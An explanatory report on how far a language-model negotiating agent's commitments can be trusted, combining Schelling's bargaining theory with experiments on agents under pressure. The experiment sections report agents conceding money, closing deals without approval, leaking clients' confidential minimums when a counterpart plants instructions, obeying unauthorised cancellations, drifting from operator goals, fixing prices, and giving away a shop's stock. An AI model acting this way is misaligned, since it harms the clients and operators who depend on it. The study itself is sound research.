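# How credible is an AI agent's commitment if persuasion can undo it?

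## What makes a commitment worth something in bargaining

A commitment is a pledge to do something later, even if doing something else would then look better. Economists have studied commitments since the 1950s because they can settle who gets what in a negotiation. The subject matters again now that people can hand a negotiation to an AI agent built on a language model. Such an agent can make a demand or a promise as easily as a person can, but the other side can try to talk it out of either one.

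Suppose a selling agent and a buying agent can make a deal that creates a surplus of 1, but both get nothing unless they agree on how to divide it. The seller announces that it will take no less than 0.8. The announcement doesn't change the deal itself, and the seller would still gain from accepting 0.5, so the buyer's reply depends on what it expects the seller to do with a lower offer. If the buyer believes the announcement, it accepts 0.2 rather than get nothing. If it doesn't, it offers an even split, because it expects the seller to prefer 0.5 to nothing. The announcement gets the seller an extra 0.3 only if the buyer believes it.

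Worse, the buyer may disbelieve the announcement and offer 0.5 when the seller meant it and refuses. The result is an impasse, where the deal is lost because neither side gives way. The buyer must therefore decide how far to rely on the seller's commitment. This report calls the party in that position, human or AI, the counterpart.

### Why giving up options can help

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that when two sides are dividing a gain, the negotiator with less freedom often does better: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Within that range, either side would retreat if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious place to stop. A party that makes its own retreat impossible, or too damaging, creates that stopping place.

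In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he will go no higher does little, because the seller knows he would. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

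The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and again as Schelling (1980). In the book, Schelling compared commitment to having the first move. Once the house buyer has committed, the seller can only sell at $16,000 or keep the house. But the outcome still depends on the seller's choice, which the buyer can influence only through the seller's expectations. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

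The tactic works only if the party commits before the counterpart acts, the counterpart observes the commitment, and the party will actually carry it out. In Schelling's example of two people bargaining by letter, timing and observation fail because each signs a binding demand before the other's letter arrives, which locks them into demands that cannot both be met. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says that a commitment must be observable and irreversible, and illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who removes the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver sees it happen.

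The third condition does not require strict irreversibility. Schelling treated a firm commitment as a penalty that a party attaches to every course of action except the one it has named. The penalty must outweigh whatever the party would gain by giving way, and one that is too small can be worse than none. If the seller in the opening bargain will forfeit 0.6 for accepting less than 0.8, the buyer can offer 0.61. The seller will accept, because it keeps 0.01 after the forfeit and would get nothing by refusing, but it might have received half without the forfeit.

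The size of the demand may matter too. Dutta (2024) builds on Schelling's essay with a bargaining model in which concessions are costly and a player's ability to commit depends on what they demand.

### Cheap talk and threats that nobody would carry out

Without a bet behind it, the seller's announcement is what economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes.

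Cheap talk can be worth something. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together and have not said where. One says she is going to a particular restaurant, and the other has good reason to believe her. Her message is "self-signaling" because she would want him to believe it only if it were true. It is also "self-committing" because once she thinks he believes it, she has a reason to go there.

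The demand for 0.8 does badly on both tests. A seller that intends to accept 0.5 wants the buyer to believe the demand just as much as a seller that intends to refuse. And although a buyer that believes the demand will concede 0.8, that belief gives the seller no reason to turn down 0.5 if the buyer offers it.

However, much depends on the rules of the bargain. Suppose both sides had to name their shares once, at the same moment, and lost the deal if the shares came to more than 1. If the seller expected the buyer to believe it would name 0.8, and so to ask for 0.2, the seller would do best to name 0.8. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, lists bargaining in which both sides know all the payoffs among the situations where talk can bring partial coordination. In his analysis, even a small conflict of interest rules out complete coordination.

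A threat is non-credible if its maker would have no reason to carry it out when the time came. Schelling built that reluctance into his definition of a threat, in which the threatener says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do. In his example, the first player can earn 2 from its favourite move if the second player then responds in its own interest. The second player threatens a response that would leave both with zero unless the first settles for a move worth 1. If the first player disbelieves the threat, it is "nothing at all" and the first player takes the 2. If the first player believes it, the threat works because 1 is better than 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the threatener may even stand to lose more than its target. The refusal of 0.5 in the opening bargain is a threat of this kind, because the seller would lose 0.5 as well.

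For Schelling, a move differs from mere talk because it changes the game, by imposing a loss or a risk or by narrowing later choices. He counted enforceable threats and promises as moves, although they consist of words. Whether an AI agent's announcement is a move therefore depends on what would stop the agent from doing otherwise, not on the wording.

### Demands and promises

The seller's 0.8 is a committed demand, which is a commitment to refuse any deal worse than a stated one. The counterpart gains if the seller breaks it. A promise is a commitment to do something for the counterpart, such as deliver on Friday or keep a trade secret, so the counterpart gains if it is kept.

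Both kinds of commitment can get a party a better deal. Schelling observes that corporations count the "right" to be sued among their legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would happily promise not to inform on him, but both may search desperately for a way to make that promise binding.

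Committed demands and promises differ in who may cancel them. A committed demand is useless if the counterpart can cancel it, so Schelling has the bargainer make the commitment to a third party, real or fictitious. A promise is made to the counterpart, who can insist on it or cancel it. A release is the cancellation of a promise by the person it is owed to, or by someone whom that person or the agent's operator authorises.

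Schelling considered defining a promise as a commitment that the other side welcomes, but gave a counterexample. In one of his games, a threat works only if the player making it also makes a promise. Together, the threat and promise leave the second player with 4, instead of the 5 it would have had if neither had been possible. Once the second player has complied, however, it wants the promise kept, because otherwise it gets zero.

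When persuasion can sway an agent, the counterpart has good reason to argue against a demand the agent has committed to, but would argue against a promise only to get better terms. A promise is more at risk from other people, such as a rival customer who asks for the same delivery slot, or from later instructions that conflict with it.

Threats may also be harder to prove than promises. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's study of how future AI systems might bind themselves to one another, points out that checking a commitment often takes effort from both sides. The beneficiary of a promise will make that effort, but the target of a threat may prefer not to listen. Leskelä therefore suggests that threats and cooperation could need quite different mechanisms.

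### Where a language-model agent keeps its commitment

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing what is likely to come next from its context, which is all the text in front of it. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop, adding incoming messages to the context and carrying out the actions the model writes. In the opening bargain, the seller's context might begin with instructions from its operator, the firm or person that runs it, including one to accept no less than 0.8. The buyer's messages and the seller's replies follow. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, typically stay fixed, so in the simplest arrangement everything specific to this negotiation exists only in the context.

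The commitment is then one line in a text that the counterpart also adds to, and no separate part of the model protects the 0.8 while the rest processes the buyer's case for 0.5. Developers train models to give an operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's messages, and the software normally marks which is which. But this priority is a learned tendency that has to hold at every reply, and it sometimes fails, at rates that vary a good deal between models and settings. A long negotiation can make failure more likely, because the buyer's messages pile up while the instruction remains a single line. If the context grows too long, software that summarises the older parts may also make the instruction less precise or lose it.

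In-context pressure is anything an agent reads during its work that pushes it off a commitment, whether arguments, appeals, repeated requests or the accumulated conversation. Erosion is the failure of a sincere commitment under this pressure. A seller that never meant to hold out for 0.8 was bluffing, and its acceptance of 0.5 is a planned breach. If the seller meant to hold out but accepted 0.5 after twenty messages, its commitment eroded. The buyer gets the same deal in both cases, but evidence of sincerity would have exposed only the bluff. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own, and concedes that an agent's model of itself may be wrong. The seller whose commitment eroded had this problem, since it reported its intentions accurately but did not act on them.

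Arguing an opponent out of a commitment is an old tactic. Schelling calls it casuistry, in which a negotiator shows an opponent that the opponent is not really committed or has miscalculated. For example, if a union has staked its position on "productivity", the other side can try to show that the word is ambiguous. Schelling also warned that skill in debate is not always an advantage in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. One of his remedies was to send an agent whose instructions are visibly difficult or impossible to change. A language-model agent also has written instructions, but the other side can add text to the same document.

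An operator can instead train the commitment into the model's weights, for instance by rewarding the model over many practice bargains for refusing low offers. A message cannot delete this training, but a clever one may get around it, because the refusal still depends on how the model processes the context. The counterpart also cannot easily identify the disposition by inspecting the weights. Leskelä suggests deploying an agent for only one bargaining situation and training it where observers can follow the details, but doubts that anyone could cleanly separate the bargaining from carrying out the deal.

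Program code can enforce the commitment outside the model. If the software that submits the seller's acceptances blocks every deal below 0.8, a buyer who persuades the model to accept less still gets no deal unless it also persuades whoever can change the code. The drawback is that code is rigid. A minimum price is easy to write as a rule, but Leskelä thinks that simple automatic devices probably could not represent most of the interesting contracts.

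A contract leaves the agent free to concede but makes its operator pay if it does. This is similar to Schelling's example of a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller then negotiates with the third party instead of the buyer, so the commitment is worth something to the extent that the third party is harder to reach or has less reason to concede.

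A commitment that exists only in the context has none of these supports. The agent gives up nothing by writing it, the counterpart usually cannot inspect it, and a good enough argument may undo it, so it looks very much like cheap talk. But a seller that rejects an offer of 0.5 nine times in ten is a different opponent from one that would always accept it, and a buyer that treats them alike will lose deals. The two sellers differ in their hold probability, *h*, which is the chance that an agent still acts on its commitment when performance falls due. The questions are whether a commitment that persuasion can undo is merely cheap talk and, if not, how much the counterpart should discount it.

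## How often language-model agents give way under pressure

We can estimate *h* by putting agents under pressure and counting how often they give way. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, but most of their experiments tested an instruction, such as to keep some money or to maximise profit, rather than a commitment in the sense used here. The results are still relevant to *h*, because a commitment that exists only in the context can fail in the same way. But an agent that abandons an instruction has not broken a promise to the counterpart, and it might treat a promise differently.

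### Pressure from the counterpart

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games that fifteen agents played in pairs. In each game, one agent, the holder, starts with a fictional $100. Its prompt tells it to prioritize keeping as much as possible, but allows it to donate or invest the money if it judges that reasonable. The other agent, the requester, has up to ten messages to raise money for a cause. It may appeal to emotion or logic, but may not threaten or deceive. A separate model reads the holder's replies and records any definite sum the holder offers.

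The instruction to keep the money is a proxy for a commitment. As with a committed demand, the counterpart gains if the holder gives way. But the holder never announces a position, and its prompt leaves room for generosity, so giving money away does not strictly breach the instruction.

On average, the holders gave away about a fifth of the money, but some gave almost nothing and one gave more than four fifths. Every agent played every other in both roles, so Sadab and colleagues could measure how much of the difference was due to each side. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance (a measure of how spread out the results were), while the requester's explained 2%. Changing the holder could shift the average loss by as much as 84 percentage points, compared with 25 for changing the requester.

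A few extreme agents widen that gap. Three of the holders lost less than 2% of their money, and two agents that the researchers had trained to be persuasive were unusually easy to persuade. Without those five, the holder's share was still larger, at 22% against 4%, but the researchers' interval for the ratio between the two shares runs from 1.4 to 8.9.

About half of the variance in results was not attributable to either agent. The same two agents could reach quite different results if they met again under the same rules, so even a counterpart that knew exactly which model it faced could predict the result only as a probability.

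The requesters may have taken a small share only because all fifteen wrote much the same thing. To check, the researchers had requesters plead for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group in the other half. The messages changed a good deal, but requesters took 20% of the money with one appeal and 22% with the other, and a statistical test ruled out all but a small effect. The researchers tried only one change of emphasis, and most of the requesters were ordinary models with no special training, so a more skilful counterpart might well do better.

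The holder gave away nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%. It gave away some money, but no more than half, in about 39%, and more than half but not all in only 3%. A holder that went past the halfway point therefore usually lost everything. This suggests that holders were not steadily worn down by each message, since many games would then have ended with losses of $60 or $80. Some gradual slippage may still have occurred in the games with smaller losses.

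Holders whose first gift was larger were more likely to go on to give everything. They did so in 4% of games when the first gift was $5 or less, 80% when it was between $25 and $50, and 95% when it was above $50. The timing of the first gift made little difference. Holders lost an average of 38.5% when they first gave something in their opening reply and 41.6% when they first gave something later.

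Refusing the opening request mattered more. All fifteen holders had the same instruction, but they refused the first request between 27% and 100% of the time, and those that refused more often lost less overall. The rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. Part of this correlation is built in, because the first gift counts toward the total loss. The researchers therefore measured refusals in one half of each holder's games and losses in the other half, and the correlation was about the same. Every holder that refused at least three quarters of opening requests lost less than 13% of its money. A low refusal rate did not always lead to a large loss, however. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused only 27% of opening requests but lost 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

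Sadab and colleagues then showed that training can greatly change this behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant is always the one persuading and almost never declines anything. Although nothing in the dialogues taught the model to give money away, its average loss as a holder rose from 12% to 84%, and its chance of conceding something in its first reply rose from 14% to 71%. A company that trains a sales agent to be persuasive might weaken the agent's resistance to persuasion in the same way without noticing, because the usual safety tests use harmful requests, and a request for a donation is not one.

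In the opposite experiment, they trained an even smaller model to imitate two of the holders that never lost, using only games in which the requester got nothing. Its average loss fell from 95% of the money to 1%. They also trained a better requester by the same method, which took 99% of the money from the untrained small holder and 2% from the trained one. Each of these results comes from one small model and one training recipe, so the effect sizes may not hold for other models.

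In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested something closer to a committed demand. In this benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a client over matters such as a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. Its instructions include a minimum it must never go below, a range of offers it may accept only with the client's approval, and sometimes documents it may share only with permission. A fixed program decides what the other side offers. Liu combined 252 situations with seven counterpart tactics to make 1,764 scenarios. Seventeen open-weight (publicly downloadable) models played 1,435 of these.

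The minimum in the client's mandate serves as the commitment here, and the agents mostly respected it. Fifteen of the seventeen accepted a deal below the minimum in between 1% and 6% of episodes. The other two, both very small models, did so in 13% and 26%. Many episodes ended without a deal, so these percentages would be higher if they counted only episodes that ended in one.

Agents were less careful with the rest of the mandate. Depending on the model, they closed a deal or shared a document without the necessary approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, and told the other side the client's minimum in 2% to 80%. Across all the models, 48% of agreements were ones in which the agent had breached the client's limits, exceeded its authority or disclosed confidential information at least once. In 30% of situations the client raised the minimum partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed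 met the old minimum but not the new one.

Revealing a client's true minimum differs from announcing a committed demand because it gives away the figure that the announcement is meant to hide. When an agent reveals that minimum, the program in Liu's benchmark offers exactly that amount.

Liu ran every situation under all seven tactics, so each tactic could be compared with a cooperative counterpart in the same situation. On average, the most effective tactic was planting an instruction to the agent in the counterpart's message, which raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points. A low opening offer with slow concessions raised it by 6 points, and a pretext for asking about confidential matters by 4. False deadlines and invented rules had no detectable effect. The agents coped fairly well with ordinary bargaining pressure and less well with text that looked like an order.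 This is consistent with the counterpart writing into the same context as the operator. For nine of the seventeen models, however, some other tactic raised the breach rate more than planted instructions did.

With one model, Liu also tried a check in program code to block unauthorised agreements. The check stopped nearly all of them, but it did not prevent disclosure because it did not read the agent's messages.

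### Pressure from third parties

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated company chat to test whether an agent keeps a promise when other people try to cancel it. A colleague, Alice, asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as to book a room when the agenda is final, and the agent promises to. In most episodes somebody later cancels the request. After more messages on other subjects, the condition comes true, and the researchers check whether the agent acts.

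The researchers varied who cancels and how. The person cancelling may be Alice, someone she has named to decide for her, another colleague or her manager, or the cancellation may come from an automated account. The message may be direct, a hint or second-hand. There are fifteen such cases. Crossing them with two operator policies, two lengths of wait (short and long), eight kinds of task and three sets of wording gives 1,440 episodes. The researchers used a quarter of these to tune their prompts and reported results from the other 1,080.

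This is the only one of the controlled experiments that includes an actual promise, and only Alice or someone with the authority can release the agent from it. But the researchers wrote the promise into the agent's side of the conversation, in the same words every time, so the models never chose to make it. A model that had chosen to might have kept the promise more or less often.

The table gives three failure rates for each of six models, in percent, first without a written policy on who may cancel and then with one. The middle column counts only cases where the agent dropped the promise without first asking Alice.

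| Model | Drops the promise though nobody cancelled | Drops it on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Carries it out after a valid release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 6 | 18 → 13 | 67 → 62 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 → 6 | 19 → 5 | 53 → 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 67 | 61 → 56 | 32 → 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 → 25 | 64 → 21 | 4 → 8 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 → 28 | 58 → 24 | 21 → 49 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 → 17 | 28 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

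The first column is a baseline from episodes in which nobody pressured the agent. Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled. It did no worse after a colleague tried to cancel, so its failures were mostly due to forgetting rather than yielding. Some of the baseline failures come from a flaw in one of the six tasks behind these figures, in which Alice asks the agent to post an announcement without saying what it should contain. Three of the models, including gpt-6.1-sol, tend to ask for the text instead of posting.

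Above that baseline, the larger models gave way readily to a single plain request, with no argument or repeated pressure. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases when a colleague of Alice's directly told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. The middle column is lower because it also covers hints and automated notices, which gpt-6.1-sol usually checked with Alice.

The smaller models had the opposite problem. When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still went ahead in 69% of cases. The transcripts show it acknowledging her message and then booking the room a few turns later, when the agenda became final. Counting only kept promises would therefore overstate how reliable such a model is, since it goes ahead after a stranger tries to cancel partly because it loses track of what anyone has told it.

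Without a policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who revived a promise Alice had cancelled, each in at least 67% of cases. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

Under the one-paragraph written policy, only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it, and the agent should check any other cancellation with the requester. The policy fixed the larger models' main weakness, which was dropping a promise on the wrong person's word. The rate fell from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B, which is no higher than Qwen's baseline. But the policy barely helped the smaller models handle valid cancellations, and it made gpt-6-luna much worse at handling them.

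Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model lacks. The larger models can follow the conversation but lack the rule about who may cancel, which a paragraph can supply. The smaller ones lose track of whether a promise is still in force. Adding a reminder at every turn of who had received the promise reduced wrongful cancellations. However, it made three of the models carry out cancelled promises more often, because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled. When the reminder also recorded valid releases, this error fell sharply in most models.

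Five of the models then kept such a record themselves, in a ledger of promises and their current status. Without the policy, the ledger cut Qwen3.5-9B's failures to honour a valid release from 67% to 6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 53% to 4%. However, the models also recorded 42% to 85% of cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on those entries. After subtracting the baseline, the rate at which Gemma wrongly dropped promises rose from 11% to 55%. With both the ledger and the policy, all five models were more accurate overall than with the policy alone, but the improvement was statistically clear only for gpt-6-luna, which rose from 49% to 83%.

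### Pressure from accumulated context

A long record of earlier work can also push an agent off course, even if no single message in it would. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated hedge fund. The operator instructs the agent to pursue a goal, usually maximising profit, which stands in for the commitment. Over 30 steps, the agent then receives news and stakeholder messages that press it to cut emissions instead. The two goals require different investments, so the researchers can measure drift by how much of the budget the agent has put into the wrong stocks.

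Under direct pressure, the newer models, all from 2025, showed practically no drift over the 30 steps. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did drift.

The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had abandoned the profit goal and had the newer models continue it for ten more steps. The instructions still named profit as the goal, but the context included a long series of decisions that went against it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had previously kept to the goal, followed the earlier decisions away from it and generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that write out their reasoning first usually identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In a harder version, in which the goal changed partway through the earlier run, only GPT-5.1 did.

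In a bargain, this might happen when an operator replaces an agent mid-negotiation, or when an agent reads a record of its predecessor's concessions. If the old agent has already come down from 0.8 to 0.6, its successor may hold at 0.6 or keep conceding.

An agent's past actions can also make it more likely to continue as before. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. For the same reason, a seller with twenty refusals in its context may be more likely to refuse again, which would fit the results for holders that refused at the start and lost little. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

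A model's obedience to its operator was a poor predictor of whether it would drift under indirect pressure. When a user message simply contradicted the operator's goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the operator every time. Qwen3-235B followed the operator the next most often, but it was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly obeyed the user in this test, although it had not drifted during 30 steps of indirect pressure.

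Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first, despite messages and deaths that gave it reason to prioritize by medical need. Most models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini recovered there, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made it easier to return to the goal. Small differences between models mean little, because each experiment was run only ten times in the hedge fund and five times in the emergency room, and the newer models all inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run.

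In the company chat, a longer wait between a cancellation and the moment to act had no consistent effect across the six models. Llama-3.1-8B dropped promises far more often after a long wait, but Gemma-4-12B and gpt-6-luna dropped them less often.

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), from two research fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's, links this default persona to a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The model's position along that direction is "somewhat fragile", and both deliberate prompting and certain kinds of ordinary conversation can move it away from the assistant end. This could be one way commitments erode, since an agent that has slipped into another character may no longer act on what it undertook as an assistant. However, a change of persona is not in itself a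 broken commitment, and the finding does not provide a value for *h*.

### A shop that withdrew its discounts and brought them back

*Project Vend* describes how Anthropic had a version of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, which staff called Claudius, was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the office chat system.

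Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and reducing prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, and Claudius agreed. After further discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

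Unlike in the experiments, the agent here announced its own policy to the people it would affect. The policy resembles a committed demand, since customers gained when it failed. But a rate can't be estimated from one reversal, and the cause of this one is uncertain. Customers may have pressured Claudius into dropping the policy, or Claudius may have lost track of it. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties. The company also suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests, which could explain why Claudius both adopted the policy and dropped it so readily.

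The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, reported in December 2025, used newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, which had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so the chief executive was not much of an obstacle to a customer who had persuaded Claudius.

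Anthropic gives more credit to firmer prompts and to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also notes that employees had grown tired of asking for deals. Part of the fall in discounts may therefore reflect weaker pressure rather than a more resistant agent. Some employees still found ways to manipulate Claudius.

In November 2025 Anthropic installed the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. One of the paper's journalists describes what happened in an article that Globes published in Hebrew translation as *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. The first version of the agent, again running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then the newsroom gave almost 70 journalists access, and the agent resisted less as they bargained with it. One journalist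 spent more than 140 messages persuading it to take on a different identity, and it then announced a giveaway. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

The few early users would have had good reason to think the agent reliable. More people then pressed it under the same instructions. If each of 70 people has even a small chance of success and one success is enough, the agent will probably give way to someone.

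### What the rates cannot show

These results vary with the model and the prompt, so none of the figures is the hold probability of language-model agents in general. Given identical instructions, the fifteen holders had average losses ranging from zero to 84%. The prompt can matter as much as the model, as when one paragraph of policy almost eliminated gpt-6.1-sol's wrongful cancellations. In the hedge fund, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the instructions explicitly said that it must use the whole budget, including shares it already held. Under the vaguer wording it appeared to drift, but it may have misunderstood the instructions.

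The same model can be generous in one task and ruthless in another. When Claude Opus 4.6 held $100, it gave away 30% of it on average. Yet Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes the same model fixing prices with its rivals in a simulated vending business and selling stock to desperate competitors at a steep markup. In that simulation, the model was told more forcefully to maximise profits, and it faced rivals instead of fundraisers. A counterpart that had seen only one of these tests would have badly misjudged how the model behaved in the other.

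Many of the models tested are small or old. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models, and the newest model in the hedge-fund experiment was GPT-5.1. Sadab and colleagues warn that companies can change a commercial model while still offering it, so a measured rate may not apply to the current version.

The pressure was artificial too. In the games over $100, the requester was not allowed to deceive and could not supply evidence or make an enforceable commitment. Liu's counterpart followed a script, and the colleague who cancelled Alice's request did not argue when the agent hesitated. A real counterpart could choose when to apply pressure and change its approach after a refusal, so these rates may overstate how well an agent would resist. They may also understate it, because no agent or operator in the experiments stood to lose anything real by giving way, as the house buyer with a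 $5,000 bet would.

A record of an agent's actions isn't enough to determine whether the agent was persuaded to abandon a commitment, forgot it or planned to break it all along. Wei and colleagues came closest to separating these causes, by counting the promises that agents dropped when nobody was pressing them. A similar baseline for committed demands would require giving sellers a low offer, without any argument, after they announce a price. None of these studies ran that test or the one that would matter most in the opening bargain, where a seller announces 0.8 to the buyer and then has to refuse 0.5 after twenty messages.

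## Whether a commitment that persuasion can undo is cheap talk

There is a strong case that a commitment is cheap talk if persuasion can undo it. The seller can send the same demand for 0.8 to every buyer, and nobody fines it for accepting 0.5 afterwards. The buyer cannot see how the seller's model will answer the twentieth message, and even a sincere seller may not know. The demand therefore looks costless, non-binding and unverifiable, like other cheap talk.

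The measured hold rates do not refute this view. A seller that refuses 0.5 nine times in ten may just be stubborn, and might have refused as often without announcing anything. The rate would then be due to the seller's stubbornness, with no effect from the commitment.

### Whether making the commitment changes the later act

Given that objection, the hold probability *h* should be compared with how often the agent would have performed the act anyway. The table compares four invented sellers.

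| Seller | Refuses 0.5 if it has announced nothing | Refuses 0.5 after announcing 0.8 | What the announcement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | Cheap talk, usually false |
| B | 90% | 90% | Cheap talk, usually true |
| C | 10% | 60% | Partial commitment |
| D | 10% | 100% | Full commitment |

A partial commitment binds with a probability strictly between zero and one, or carries a penalty if its maker revokes it. Seller C gives way in four negotiations out of ten, and a buyer that can keep asking without penalty may push that figure much higher. But C's announcement still affected its behavior, unlike seller B's. A buyer should nevertheless expect B to hold out more often than C. B refuses for reasons unrelated to its announcement, so it may stop if those reasons disappear.

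Whether an agent's commitment is cheap talk depends little on two of the usual criteria, that the statement costs nothing to make and that it cannot be verified. Signing a contract costs almost nothing too, but the signature matters because of what it changes afterwards. The buyer cannot check in advance how this negotiation will end, but somebody can run the same model through a thousand others and count how often it keeps its commitment.

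C differs from B in whether the words bind. Words bind the rational negotiator of economic theory only if breaking them would leave it worse off, because nothing else would alter its choice. The penalty can be a damaged reputation as well as a fine. *Persuasion for the long run* analyses speakers whose only source of credibility is the wish to keep a good public record for accuracy, and finds that such a record can support communication that a single conversation could not. An agent can benefit from such a record only if later counterparts can recognise it or its operator.

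A language model might also keep its word even if breaking it carried no penalty. What it has written becomes part of the context for its next reply, so writing "no less than 0.8" could make a refusal more likely. Menon and colleagues saw a related effect in the simulated hedge fund, where some models kept to their earlier goal despite new instructions.

An operator can also put the commitment in instructions that the buyer never sees, such as "accept no less than 0.8", and the seller can then repeat it to the buyer. Instructions do change what agents do, as the written policy did in Wei and colleagues' company chat, so the instruction is a real partial commitment and the seller's announcement only reports it. But a seller with no such instruction could announce the same thing, so the buyer may have no reason to believe a commitment that is real. Schelling's house buyer would have the same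 problem as this seller if he had made his bet but could not show it to anyone.

### What words can convey by themselves

Cheap talk can inform, as it did for the two colleagues choosing a restaurant, but it doesn't always. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages. The speaker then has no reason to choose them carefully, so they carry no information and the listener has no reason to start paying attention. This is an equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Cheap-talk games often have other equilibria too.

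*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that how much a speaker can convey depends on how closely its interests match the listener's. Suppose a contractor's agent knows the size of a job, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The client wants to set a budget equal to that size, and the contractor wants a budget 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the budget it wants. Exact figures cannot be credible, because if the client believed them, the agent would add 0.1 to each.

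Two rough messages can be credible. Suppose the contractor says "small" for jobs under 0.3 and "large" for the rest. The client then budgets the average of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A contractor whose job is exactly 0.3 wants a budget of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. It does better to say "small" if its job is smaller and "large" if its job is larger. The client therefore learns something true, even though the contractor faces no penalty for lying. If the contractor wanted a budget 0.25 or more above the job's size, no message would be credible and only babbling would remain.

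Dividing a fixed surplus is close to the worst case for credible talk, since every extra 0.1 for the seller is 0.1 less for the buyer. Promises are more likely to be credible, because an agent that makes one often wants the arrangement to succeed. But economists have disagreed about how closely the parties' interests must match before a stated intention is credible.

In a game like one Aumann (1990) discussed, two agents each choose between a joint project and working alone. If both join, each gets 9, and if both work alone, each gets 7. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. One agent says it will join. The statement is self-committing, because if the other agent believes it and joins, the speaker does best to join as well, for 9 instead of 8. But it is not self-signalling, because an agent that meant to work alone would also want its partner to join, to get 8 instead of 7.

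Farrell thought a statement was credible if it was self-committing. Aumann objected that the speaker would make this statement whatever it intended to do, so the listener learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin later acknowledged that Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would still help such players cooperate.

Both arguments assume that payoffs are the only link between what a player says and what it does. If making a statement itself makes an agent more likely to join, the listener has another reason to believe the statement. In this game, if the speaker joins with probability p, the listener's expected payoff is 9p from joining and 7 + p from working alone, so the listener should join only if p is at least 7/8.

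### Credibility between zero and one

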